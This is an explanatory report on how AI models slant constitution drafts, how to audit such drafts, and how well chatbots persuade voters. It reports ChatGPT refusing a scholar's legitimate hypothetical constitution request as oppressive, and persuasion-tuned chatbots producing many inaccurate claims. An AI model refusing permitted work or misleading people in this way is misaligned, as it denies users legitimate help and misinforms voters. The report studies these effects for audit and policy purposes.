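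All six model families included similar basic provisions, such as due process, protection against arbitrary termination and safeguards for the vulnerable. Beyond these, they differed in emphasis. Freedom of thought and expression made up 50% of the clauses from the Chinese company Z-AI's model, but 12% of those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Gemini and DeepSeek devoted about 20% of their clauses to prohibitions and harm, compared with roughly 8% for Mistral and Z-AI.

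These were constitutions for an imagined nation of AI agents, so "termination" meant shutting an agent down, and the floor included a minimum supply of computing power. Their themes are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would write for Hungary. The differences between models might also be smaller for a real country, where models have far more precedent to copy. In the experiment, the clauses stayed closest to existing law on subjects that human constitutions cover thoroughly, such as equality. The Z-AI figure comes from only four sessions, and two human coders agreed on a clause's theme only 64% of the time, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

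Changing the model changed the emphasis of the constitution even though the assemblies worked from the same set of briefs, and that finding does carry over to other subjects. The brief and the setup also had effects that do not depend on the subject. The brief did not ask for provisions about humans, and only 13 of the 40 drafts contained any. Even when the brief said that humans could enter the agents' world, only 9 of 20 drafts mentioned them. Of the many clauses that the researchers could trace to the debater who first proposed them, 36% came from the digital rights expert and around 15% from each of the other regular debaters. The expert always went first because the software loaded the characters in alphabetical order of file name.

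*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on real political questions from Sweden's September 2026 election. The study combined each of 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides, with each of 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a policy brief. Every request had a neutral version, one in favour of the proposal and one against it, which made 24,717 requests per model, all in Swedish. Another model then rated how strongly each reply supported or opposed the proposal.

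| Model | Proposals where most neutral requests produced entirely supportive texts | Proposals where most neutral requests produced balanced texts | Argued for when asked to | Argued against when asked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21 of 107 | 31 of 107 | 91% | 99% |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 | 83% | 98% |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 | 93% | 99% |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 | 85% | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 77 | 83% | 98% |
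| Grok | 50 | 9 | 93% | 97% |

No model mostly opposed any proposal when the request was neutral. This may partly reflect how the guides worded their proposals, but it suggests that a model tends to go along with an idea it is given. An official who asks for an article on emergency powers is likely to get an argument for them. The last two columns show the same tendency, since the models nearly always took the side named in the request.

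The models still differed on particular issues. On a scale from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support), Grok scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. On a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others +0.83. Averaged over all issues, these differences almost disappear. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the gaps between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A test that gives each model one left-right score could therefore miss a clear lean on the one article that matters. The researchers had not yet finished checking the rating model against human judges, so small differences remain uncertain.

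Models can also shape a draft by refusing to write it. In the Louisiana exercise that Canopy Forum published, the scholar M. Christian Green asked ChatGPT in April 2024 for a state constitution with a strong executive, weaker courts and narrower rights on abortion and voting. It declined, saying the request might promote oppressive ideologies and describing abortion and voting rights as fundamental human rights. Green was reassured but wondered who had told it that. Green entered the original request twice in June 2025. One reply stressed constitutional limits on the executive, and the other offered a hypothetical text that matched the request, with a disclaimer.

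Arguments can also change a model's answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action. The two models mostly agreed with each other, but their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded, and both reversed their answers every time they were given a standard counterargument. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. Still, the Swedish results show that models from 2026 follow the direction of a request, so an examiner should suspect the instructions at least as much as the model.

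### Auditing a draft

An audit tries to find out which features of a draft came from the instructions, which from the model and which from chance. It should begin with a record of the exact instructions, the model's version and settings, any documents the model received, every draft it wrote and the changes people made afterwards. The version matters because a provider can change the model behind a given name. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the model name they requested, the name returned and the dates. The record should also cover the surrounding software, since the assembly in Ricaud and Galushko's experiment favoured the digital rights expert without being instructed to.

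A record can be accurate and still mislead if officials asked for many drafts and handed over only the one they liked. If a clause appears in only 5% of a model's drafts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 drafts contains it. The government could then truthfully say that the AI had proposed the clause, even though officials had chosen it. Green kept screenshots of the Louisiana conversations, which is better than having no record, but they show only what someone chose to capture.

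The next step is to run the same brief many times, on the original model and on several others, because one new draft proves very little. If a model includes a clause half the time, between 6 and 14 of 20 drafts will usually contain it, so a difference between 8 and 12 could easily be chance. The examiner should also run a brief written by an independent body or the government's opponents. Rerunning only the original brief reproduces any slant it contains, and the consistent results can be falsely reassuring.

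Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had closely related profiles in the Swedish study, so similar drafts from these four models are not independent evidence. Part of what Ricaud and Galushko's constitutions had in common came from the brief, which told every assembly to cover rights, protections for vulnerable groups, obligations and red lines.

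The examiner can then list the clauses that appear or disappear when the model or the brief changes. In the invented referendum, suppose an examiner produces 20 drafts from each of four models with the government's brief, and 20 more from each with an independent brief. The independent brief comes with the original 40,000 submissions instead of the AI's summary.

| Clause | Government's brief, original model | Government's brief, three other models | Independent brief, all four models | Likely source |
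|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent courts | 20 of 20 | 60 of 60 | 80 of 80 | Common to all models and both briefs |
| Right to housing | 19 of 20 | 15 of 60 | 34 of 80 | The original model |
| Limit on presidential terms | 1 of 20 | 4 of 60 | 68 of 80 | The government's brief or the summary |
| President may dissolve parliament | 10 of 20 | 31 of 60 | 39 of 80 | Chance, then someone's choice of draft |

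The term limit is nearly absent under the government's brief and common under the other brief, but the table does not show whether the instructions or the summary removed it. The examiner can run the government's brief again with the original submissions instead of the summary. If the limit comes back, the summary removed it. The model was as likely to omit the dissolution clause as to include it, so the examiner should ask who picked the published version and what the other versions contained.

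Counting clauses can mislead. Wording is an unreliable guide to whether two clauses set the same rule, so people have to read them and will sometimes disagree. Counts also don't measure importance, because one sentence that abolishes term limits can outweigh a whole chapter of rights. And an examiner who compares 200 clauses at the usual 5% significance level should expect about ten false alarms even if there are no real differences.

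A draft can also be compared with existing constitutions. Ricaud and Galushko measured how far each clause was from passages in 187 national constitutions, using software that turns text into numbers so that similar passages are close together. This quickly finds unusual clauses for a person to read. But the measure depends on vocabulary as well as ideas, so a sweeping grant of power in ordinary legal language may look normal. Common provisions are not necessarily neutral either, and an unusual clause may be a good answer to a local problem.

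The draft should also fit the consultation record, but a good fit does not prove that it is neutral. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a test in which two models each derived a list of principles from the same data on people's preferences. The lists were about equally good at predicting preferences the models had not seen (65.7% and 66.0%), yet they differed substantially in content. Those principles were for AI systems, but several political constitutions could likewise fit the same 40,000 submissions, and a government could choose the one it prefers and truthfully say that it matches the record. The submissions may also carry a model's slant, since AI writing help can shift what people say in their own posts, and the people who write in are rarely a cross-section of voters.

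Omissions are the hardest thing to find, because readers tend to judge what is on the page. The examiner should therefore list the expected subjects before opening the draft, drawing on the existing constitution, the submissions and the demands of opposition parties and minorities. Local matters need special care, because a model may write a good article on free speech but overlook a regional agreement that holds the country together. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the official explanations of bills in Romania's Senate. The models did well on bills that followed a standard template but struggled with politically unusual ones, for which they could give plausible reasons that had no basis.

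A draft can also include a protection but leave out the details that would make it work. In Ricaud and Galushko's constitutions, 27 of the 86 clauses on ending an agent's existence required due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to conduct it. A checklist that covers only whether the draft mentions due process would pass all 27. For each right, the examiner should ask who enforces it, what the test is and what happens after a violation.

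A long list of omissions can make any draft look bad, even though constitutions leave most subjects to ordinary law and most voters may reject a demand made in 15% of submissions. An omission matters most when an option had real support and nobody accountable decided to drop it. If the drafting committee discussed the term limit, voted against it and published its reasons, opponents know what to campaign against. They have no decision to challenge if the software filed the requests for it under "other".

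### Human drafters also borrow and slant

Auditors who fault an AI draft for habits they would forgive in a government lawyer are being unfair, and they may push officials to hide their use of AI. Lawyers have long copied from other countries' laws, and some scholars think most legal change happens this way. Human drafters also have employers and political views. People wrote the Turkish package and the school budgets that Romer and Rosenthal had in mind, and those who drafted the budgets might sincerely have believed that more spending was good for everyone.

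Coan and Surden accept that people may do worse than models at some tasks. They mainly argue that handing a constitutional question to a model moves human judgement to the choice of model and the wording of the question, rather than removing it. They also warn that fluent, confident answers can hide the value choices behind them. Members of a drafting committee usually have known allegiances, and others can question them. Readers of a model's text have no such warning and may mistake it for a neutral starting point.

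A committee can also contain real opponents, and one model playing both government and opposition is a poor substitute for them. In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, the authoritarian character had no measurable effect on the text, and it voted for every provision when Mistral or a model called Elephant Alpha played the part.

With a full record and access to the same model, an examiner can rerun an AI's drafting 20 times in an afternoon to see whether the same article comes out, which is impossible with a human committee. The comparisons with other constitutions and the search for omissions work equally well on human drafts, so a fair audit would apply them to both, ideally including a draft that a team of lawyers wrote from the same submissions. If the lawyers also left out the term limit, the omission more likely came from the instructions they shared with the AI than from the AI itself.

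Even a scrupulous drafter, human or AI, has agenda power if their draft is the only alternative to an unpopular constitution. AI could weaken that power because opponents can now use it to write a complete rival text cheaply. This helps only if the procedure allows the rival onto the ballot. In the invented referendum, with wishes spread evenly, a rival draft that put the presidency at 0.6 would beat the one at 0.88 by 74% to 26%.

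## How AI persuades differently from people

Once the authorities settle the ballot question in the invented referendum, both sides have to win over voters. A campaign has a limited number of canvassers, who can each talk to only one voter at a time, but a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once. Since 2024, researchers have run several large experiments on how much such conversations change people's political views.

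### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these experiments, like the Google DeepMind study, ask people to rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with a model that argues for one side. DeepMind compared its models with one-sided cards, but most of the others use a control group that has no persuasive conversation or chats about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference in percentage points between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for each person's starting rating.

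The control group is needed because ratings also change for reasons other than persuasion. People reconsider when asked the same question twice, and extreme first answers tend to move towards the middle. Suppose the average rating of the draft rises from 46 to 55 among 1,000 voters who talk to the Yes campaign's chatbot, and from 46 to 48 among 1,000 who chat about gardening. The first group's rating rose by 9 points and the control group's by 2, so the effect is 7 points.

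An effect of 7 points is an average, so it doesn't mean that 7% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 7 points, in which case only those who started just below 50 changed sides. Or one voter in ten might have moved by 70 while the rest stayed put. Some researchers instead record the share of people who support a policy or intend to vote for a candidate. Both kinds of result are reported in "points", so they are easy to confuse.

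### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Conversations averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes.

In the journal version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more (52%). For GPT-4o, conversation added 2.9 points (41%). But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial issues in the United States. The two teams used different countries, issues and models, so the size of the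 benefit from conversation probably varies.

The British researchers also compared models of different sizes and changed their training and instructions.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, with open models | 2.3 |
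| The same software with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI did not design the newer version for this experiment, yet its advantage over the older one was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from 100 times as much computing power.

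The software that picks replies uses a separate model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get a strong persuader without using a large company's service, so the company's rules on political use would not stop it.

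Giving the AI personal data made it only slightly more persuasive, despite the common fear that AI will win votes by tailoring messages to each voter's profile. The researchers tried three ways of using details such as a person's starting opinion, age and party, and none increased persuasion by more than a point. But a chatbot without a profile still responds to what the voter types, so every conversation is already partly personal.

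Of the eight strategies the team tested, telling the model to supply facts worked best. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. This is a correlation, because the researchers varied the strategy and counted the claims afterwards.

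### Voters in three countries

People may be more attached to a preferred candidate than to a view on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). They ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before the 2025 elections there, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates and was told to be respectful and stick to facts.

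In the United States, the conversations moved people by 2 to 3 points on a scale from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, compares this with political advertising, which usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. One figure measures movement on a scale and the other a share of votes, so the gap is less certain than it looks. People who initially supported the other side moved most. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports shifts of almost 4 points among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and up to 10 among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland.

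Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. The table shows how many more people chose a candidate after talking to a chatbot that argued for that candidate than after talking to one that argued for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in intended votes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
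| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of both chatbots, because the comparison group heard the case for the other candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot raised intended votes for Harris by 2.1 points from before to after the conversation, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised intended votes for Trump by 1.4 points.

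The case closest to a constitutional referendum produced the largest effects. About 500 people in Massachusetts talked with an AI about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and their support shifted by 10 points or more. This may be because voters usually know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate and have fewer party loyalties attached to it. The effect on support for a draft constitution would probably fall between the two, since parties campaign over it but few people know its clauses. However, the Massachusetts sample was small and the measure covered a single subject.

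Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so openness about the aim does not cancel the persuasive effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short explanation of how models can mislead may reduce it.

Nature published the referees' reports on the voter study under its earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. One anonymous referee pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points on a scale would matter much in an election full of competing messages. Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, questioned its finding that the chatbots persuaded people politely and with facts, since the researchers had instructed them to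 do that.

### AI against trained human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They randomly matched participants with a model or a human persuader for a text conversation, usually of about 14 minutes, without telling them which they had. The topics were ten British policy proposals, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

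| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers without preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; had the topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Included four world champions; chose the topics and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
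| 43 coached debaters | The same debaters after two four-hour coaching sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The leads come from more than one statistical estimate, so the last two columns do not add up to the same total in every row.

The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard. The best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. In the coaching sessions they could practise against the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The highest estimated effect for any of the 275 laypeople and debaters was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI.

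The AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

These results apply to strangers exchanging text. None of the persuaders had the standing with voters that a friend, a local councillor or a family doctor has. The study did not test voice or face-to-face conversation. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. Real campaign volunteers often paste in prepared answers, which would make them faster than the debaters.

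### The advantage of speed

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. Over six exchanges, the AI wrote about 1,760 words and a debater about 320.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote only about 55 words at a time. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 and a margin of error under 2 points. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the fast or slow version, this is strong evidence that speed and length together produced the lead. The slow version changed both, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

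The researchers think the extra words worked mainly because they contained more claims. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the fast one made 37. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as much weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of how understood they felt fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear extra advantage for AI.

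Researchers do not yet know why messages with more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular voter cares about. Voters may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each claim. The data do not rule out this last explanation, which would worry anyone judging whether a campaign was fair.

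### Whether the effect lasts and leads to action

Part of the effect lasts for weeks, but most of it fades over several months. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments kept between 36% and 42% of their initial shift. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after a similar period. In September 2026 the team that had tested the debaters contacted its participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

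This makes timing important in a referendum. A conversation in the final week should affect opinions on polling day much more than one ten months earlier, which would have little effect left by then. These follow-ups all took place at least a month after the conversations, so how much of the effect remains after a few days is a guess.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to sign a petition or vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to 14,779 British adults, each about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study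 and 19.7 in the second. The most effective instructions, which let the model combine several techniques, raised it by 23.7 points.

The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, or across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, they could have missed a moderate correlation. But telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

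Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Campaigners make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. In the American election experiment, a pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' self-rated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points but had no significant effect on that of Harris supporters. The pro-Harris chatbot had a matching effect on Harris supporters. In the Canadian experiment, there was no significant average effect on turnout.

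An examiner who looks only for changed opinions could therefore miss a campaign that worked by raising turnout among its own supporters. In the invented referendum, 48% of likely voters already favour the draft, and a Yes chatbot might do more by getting them to the polls than by arguing with the other 52%.

In the last of the experiments with human experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. Because the sums were small, the result is weak evidence of how people would act when more is at stake.

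### Newer models and campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, because most voters encounter campaigns through advertisements. Their two experiments with 19,145 people covered seven models from four companies and two American issues. The issues were whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay, and whether the minimum wage should be $15 an hour. The experiments measured the share of people who took the side the chatbot or advertisement argued for.

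On college fees, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for a video. The estimate comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants, because a technical fault had left the minimum-wage video blank. The chatbots also had far more of people's time, since a typical conversation had seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the model. A campaign can show a one-minute video to people who would never agree to a conversation that long.

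In November 2025 the team repeated the experiment with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. The models almost never refused to argue for one side, and in this second experiment Claude refused in only one conversation.

Chen and colleagues disagree with earlier research about the role of facts. They copied the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations were more persuasive when the model suggested a concrete step, such as signing a petition, but not when it gave more sources and numbers. These are correlations, and a model may suggest a petition because the person already seems to agree. Chen and colleagues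 also criticise Lin and colleagues for testing the role of facts by forbidding some chatbots to use them. In Canada this cut the pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect on intended votes from 7.2 points to 2.5, but the drop may have occurred because a model that must avoid all facts becomes worse at conversation.

The disagreement does not invalidate the speed experiment, in which the researchers directly changed the length and pace of the replies. But it means that an instruction to use facts is not a reliable sign that a chatbot is highly persuasive. An examiner would have to test the model a campaign used, with the instructions the campaign gave it.

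All the models in these comparisons are older than those in use in December 2026. The newest, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from the first half of the year. Current models would probably persuade at least as well under the same conditions, but perhaps not much better, because larger models were only modestly more persuasive and a person can read only so much in 14 minutes. The effect of post-training is harder to predict, because a company can release a more persuasive version of a model without intending to.

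### What changes when a campaign uses AI

Researchers have directly measured how many more claims chatbots make than canvassers, but they know less about other differences, such as cost. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages. A model's reply costs far less, though the cost of changing a vote depends on how many people will talk to it.

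A chatbot is also available whenever a voter wants to talk. In the experiments, participants assigned to a human persuader found a partner less often than those assigned to the AI, because a person had to be free. None of these studies tested a chatbot that voters could return to every day for months. The effects of repeated conversations might accumulate, or people might tire of them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question for future work.

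It is even less certain how many voters AI persuasion would reach. The participants were paid to talk, and each heard from one persuader with no opponent answering back. In a real campaign, many voters would close the window, and others would talk to both sides' chatbots or ask a friend. The experiments therefore measured effects on people who had already agreed to a conversation, and applying the results to a whole electorate is an inference.

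The most important difference for a collective decision may be that one model talks to everyone. Suppose the Yes campaign sends out 5,000 canvassers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that the draft stops the president from dissolving parliament. About 500 will get it wrong, and many of the voters they mislead will have neighbours who heard the correct version. If the campaign instead uses one chatbot with a 10% chance of the same mistake, there is a 90% chance that almost nobody hears the mistake and a 10% chance that almost everyone who uses the chatbot does. The average number of misled voters is the same, but the chatbot has a 10% chance of misleading most of its audience at once.

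The example exaggerates the contrast, because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, and canvassers who work from the same briefing share its errors too. A shared mistake is also easier to find and fix, since an examiner can ask a chatbot the same question 1,000 times and a single correction reaches every later user.

Some evidence suggests that models share slants of this kind. In all three countries in the election experiments, and across different models, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more information to support some positions than others. If so, two campaigns that use the same model would not get equally good arguments from it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a model's developer could also tilt a contest deliberately by deciding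 which positions the model will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to it.

### When many of the facts are wrong

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The model's scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of the claims scored above 50, the study's generous threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

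The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined every feature that raised persuasion:

| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
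| Effect on those who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

That is roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average set-up and between six and seven in the most persuasive one.

The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws". So lying does not in itself make a campaign more persuasive. A chatbot that made the same number of claims, all accurate, would probably do just as well if there were enough true things to say.

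Listeners are little protection against false claims because they cannot tell them from true ones. In the experiments with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned something was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

People disagree about whether this is fair persuasion. The political scientist Ethan Porter, who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the results show facts can change minds even when they conflict with what people already believe. That is better news for democracy than if only fear or party loyalty worked. The philosopher Adina Roskies replied that people respond to apparent facts whether or not they are accurate. A referee of the election study argued that AI should be compared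 with cable news, social media posts and the theories of friends and family, which are often wrong too. Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

A campaign that tells its chatbot to invent evidence is clearly not persuading rationally. A campaign that tells its chatbot to be truthful, but sets it up to produce as many claims as possible and never checks them, is harder to judge. Michael Klenk's account counts this as manipulation, even though nobody intended to deceive, because the campaign did not care whether voters were getting real reasons. A campaign that checked its chatbot's claims, found few errors and corrected them would be persuading fairly.

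Using so many claims is also open to objection, even when every claim is true. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a voter meets a new one about every 23 seconds and has little time to think about any of them. Opinions formed without much thought tend not to last, so if the AI succeeded only by overwhelming people, its effects should have faded faster than those of the slower human persuaders. In the follow-up, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, which does not support that explanation. Still, both shares are small, and nobody has tested whether voters would be less persuaded if they had a day to check the claims.

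An examiner can measure accuracy much more easily than overall fairness. In the invented referendum, the examiner could draw 400 random claims from the Yes chatbot's logs and check each against the draft and public records. If 120 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 25% and 35%, or a somewhat wider range if the claims come from only a few conversations. The examiner should then look at what the errors are about, since a wrong date matters less than a wrong statement about who can dissolve parliament. Nearly all the errors will favour the Yes side, because the chatbot argues for it. The same pattern in a government chatbot that claims to be neutral would be evidence of a slant.

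## Working out whether persuasion could swing a vote

The persuasion experiments measured what happens to people who agree to talk to a chatbot. Whether such conversations could decide a referendum also depends on how many voters have one, how long the effect lasts and what the other side does in the meantime. An examiner can combine these into one estimate:

*net switches = opponents reached × share who switch × share still switched on polling day − voters the other side wins over*

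The share who switch should exclude people who would have changed sides anyway.

In the invented referendum, 2.6 million people expect to vote No on the draft constitution and 2.4 million expect to vote Yes. Each person who switches from No to Yes closes the gap by two votes, because No loses one and Yes gains one. The Yes campaign needs 100,000 net switches to tie and one more to win. Each extra supporter who votes instead of staying at home closes the gap by only one, so the campaign would need 200,000 of them to tie.

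### How many conversations it would take

The experiments support a wide range of switching rates. For three of these rates, the table shows how many No voters would have to talk to the Yes chatbot if the No campaign does nothing.

| Opponents who switch | Conversations on the eve of the vote | Conversations a month earlier, with 40% of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 2.5 million (96% of opponents) | 6.25 million (more than there are) |
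| 1 in 10 | 1 million (38%) | 2.5 million (96%) |
| 1 in 4 | 400,000 (15%) | 1 million (38%) |

The two lower rates come from press accounts of the election experiments that Lin and colleagues published in Nature. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 35 Americans who had not planned to vote for Donald Trump said they would after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot. For the pro-Harris chatbot, the figure was one in 21. In Canada and Poland, it was roughly one in 10.

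The published differences in intended votes suggest that both rates are slightly too high. They compare people who heard opposing chatbots, so each chatbot probably accounts for about half of the difference. If half the participants initially opposed their chatbot's side, the Canadian and Polish results imply that between one in 16 and one in 10 of those opponents switched. The American results imply between one in 45 and one in 32.

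The highest rate comes from policy questions. In the second 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26 percentage points, compared with a control group, among people who had opposed a policy. Grok 4, the weakest model, raised it by 17. The models were about half as effective when they argued against a policy to people who supported it, lowering support by 8 to 12 points. Arguing for a change may be easier, but both policies were left-leaning, so their opponents may instead have been more open to persuasion. The right rate for a constitution probably lies between the extremes.

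The 40% is roughly what most follow-ups found about a month after the conversations. If one in 25 opponents switched, a campaign that reached all of them a month before the vote would win over only 41,600 people and lose by 51.2% to 48.8%.

Most of the other assumptions favour the campaign. The table assumes that voters who avoid political conversations are no harder to persuade than paid volunteers, that people vote the way they tell a researcher they will minutes after a conversation, and that the campaign can find opponents without wasting conversations on its own supporters. Two assumptions work against the campaign, namely that each voter has only one conversation and that persuaded voters don't go on to persuade their spouses.

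Polling error matters as much as the other factors. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the draft really trails by 51 to 49, the campaign needs 50,000 voters to switch sides, and if it trails by 54 to 46, it needs 200,000.

### Why reach is the weak link

Researchers pay people to talk to their chatbots, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will do it, usually without pay. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. They point out that almost all research on AI persuasion tests only acceptance.

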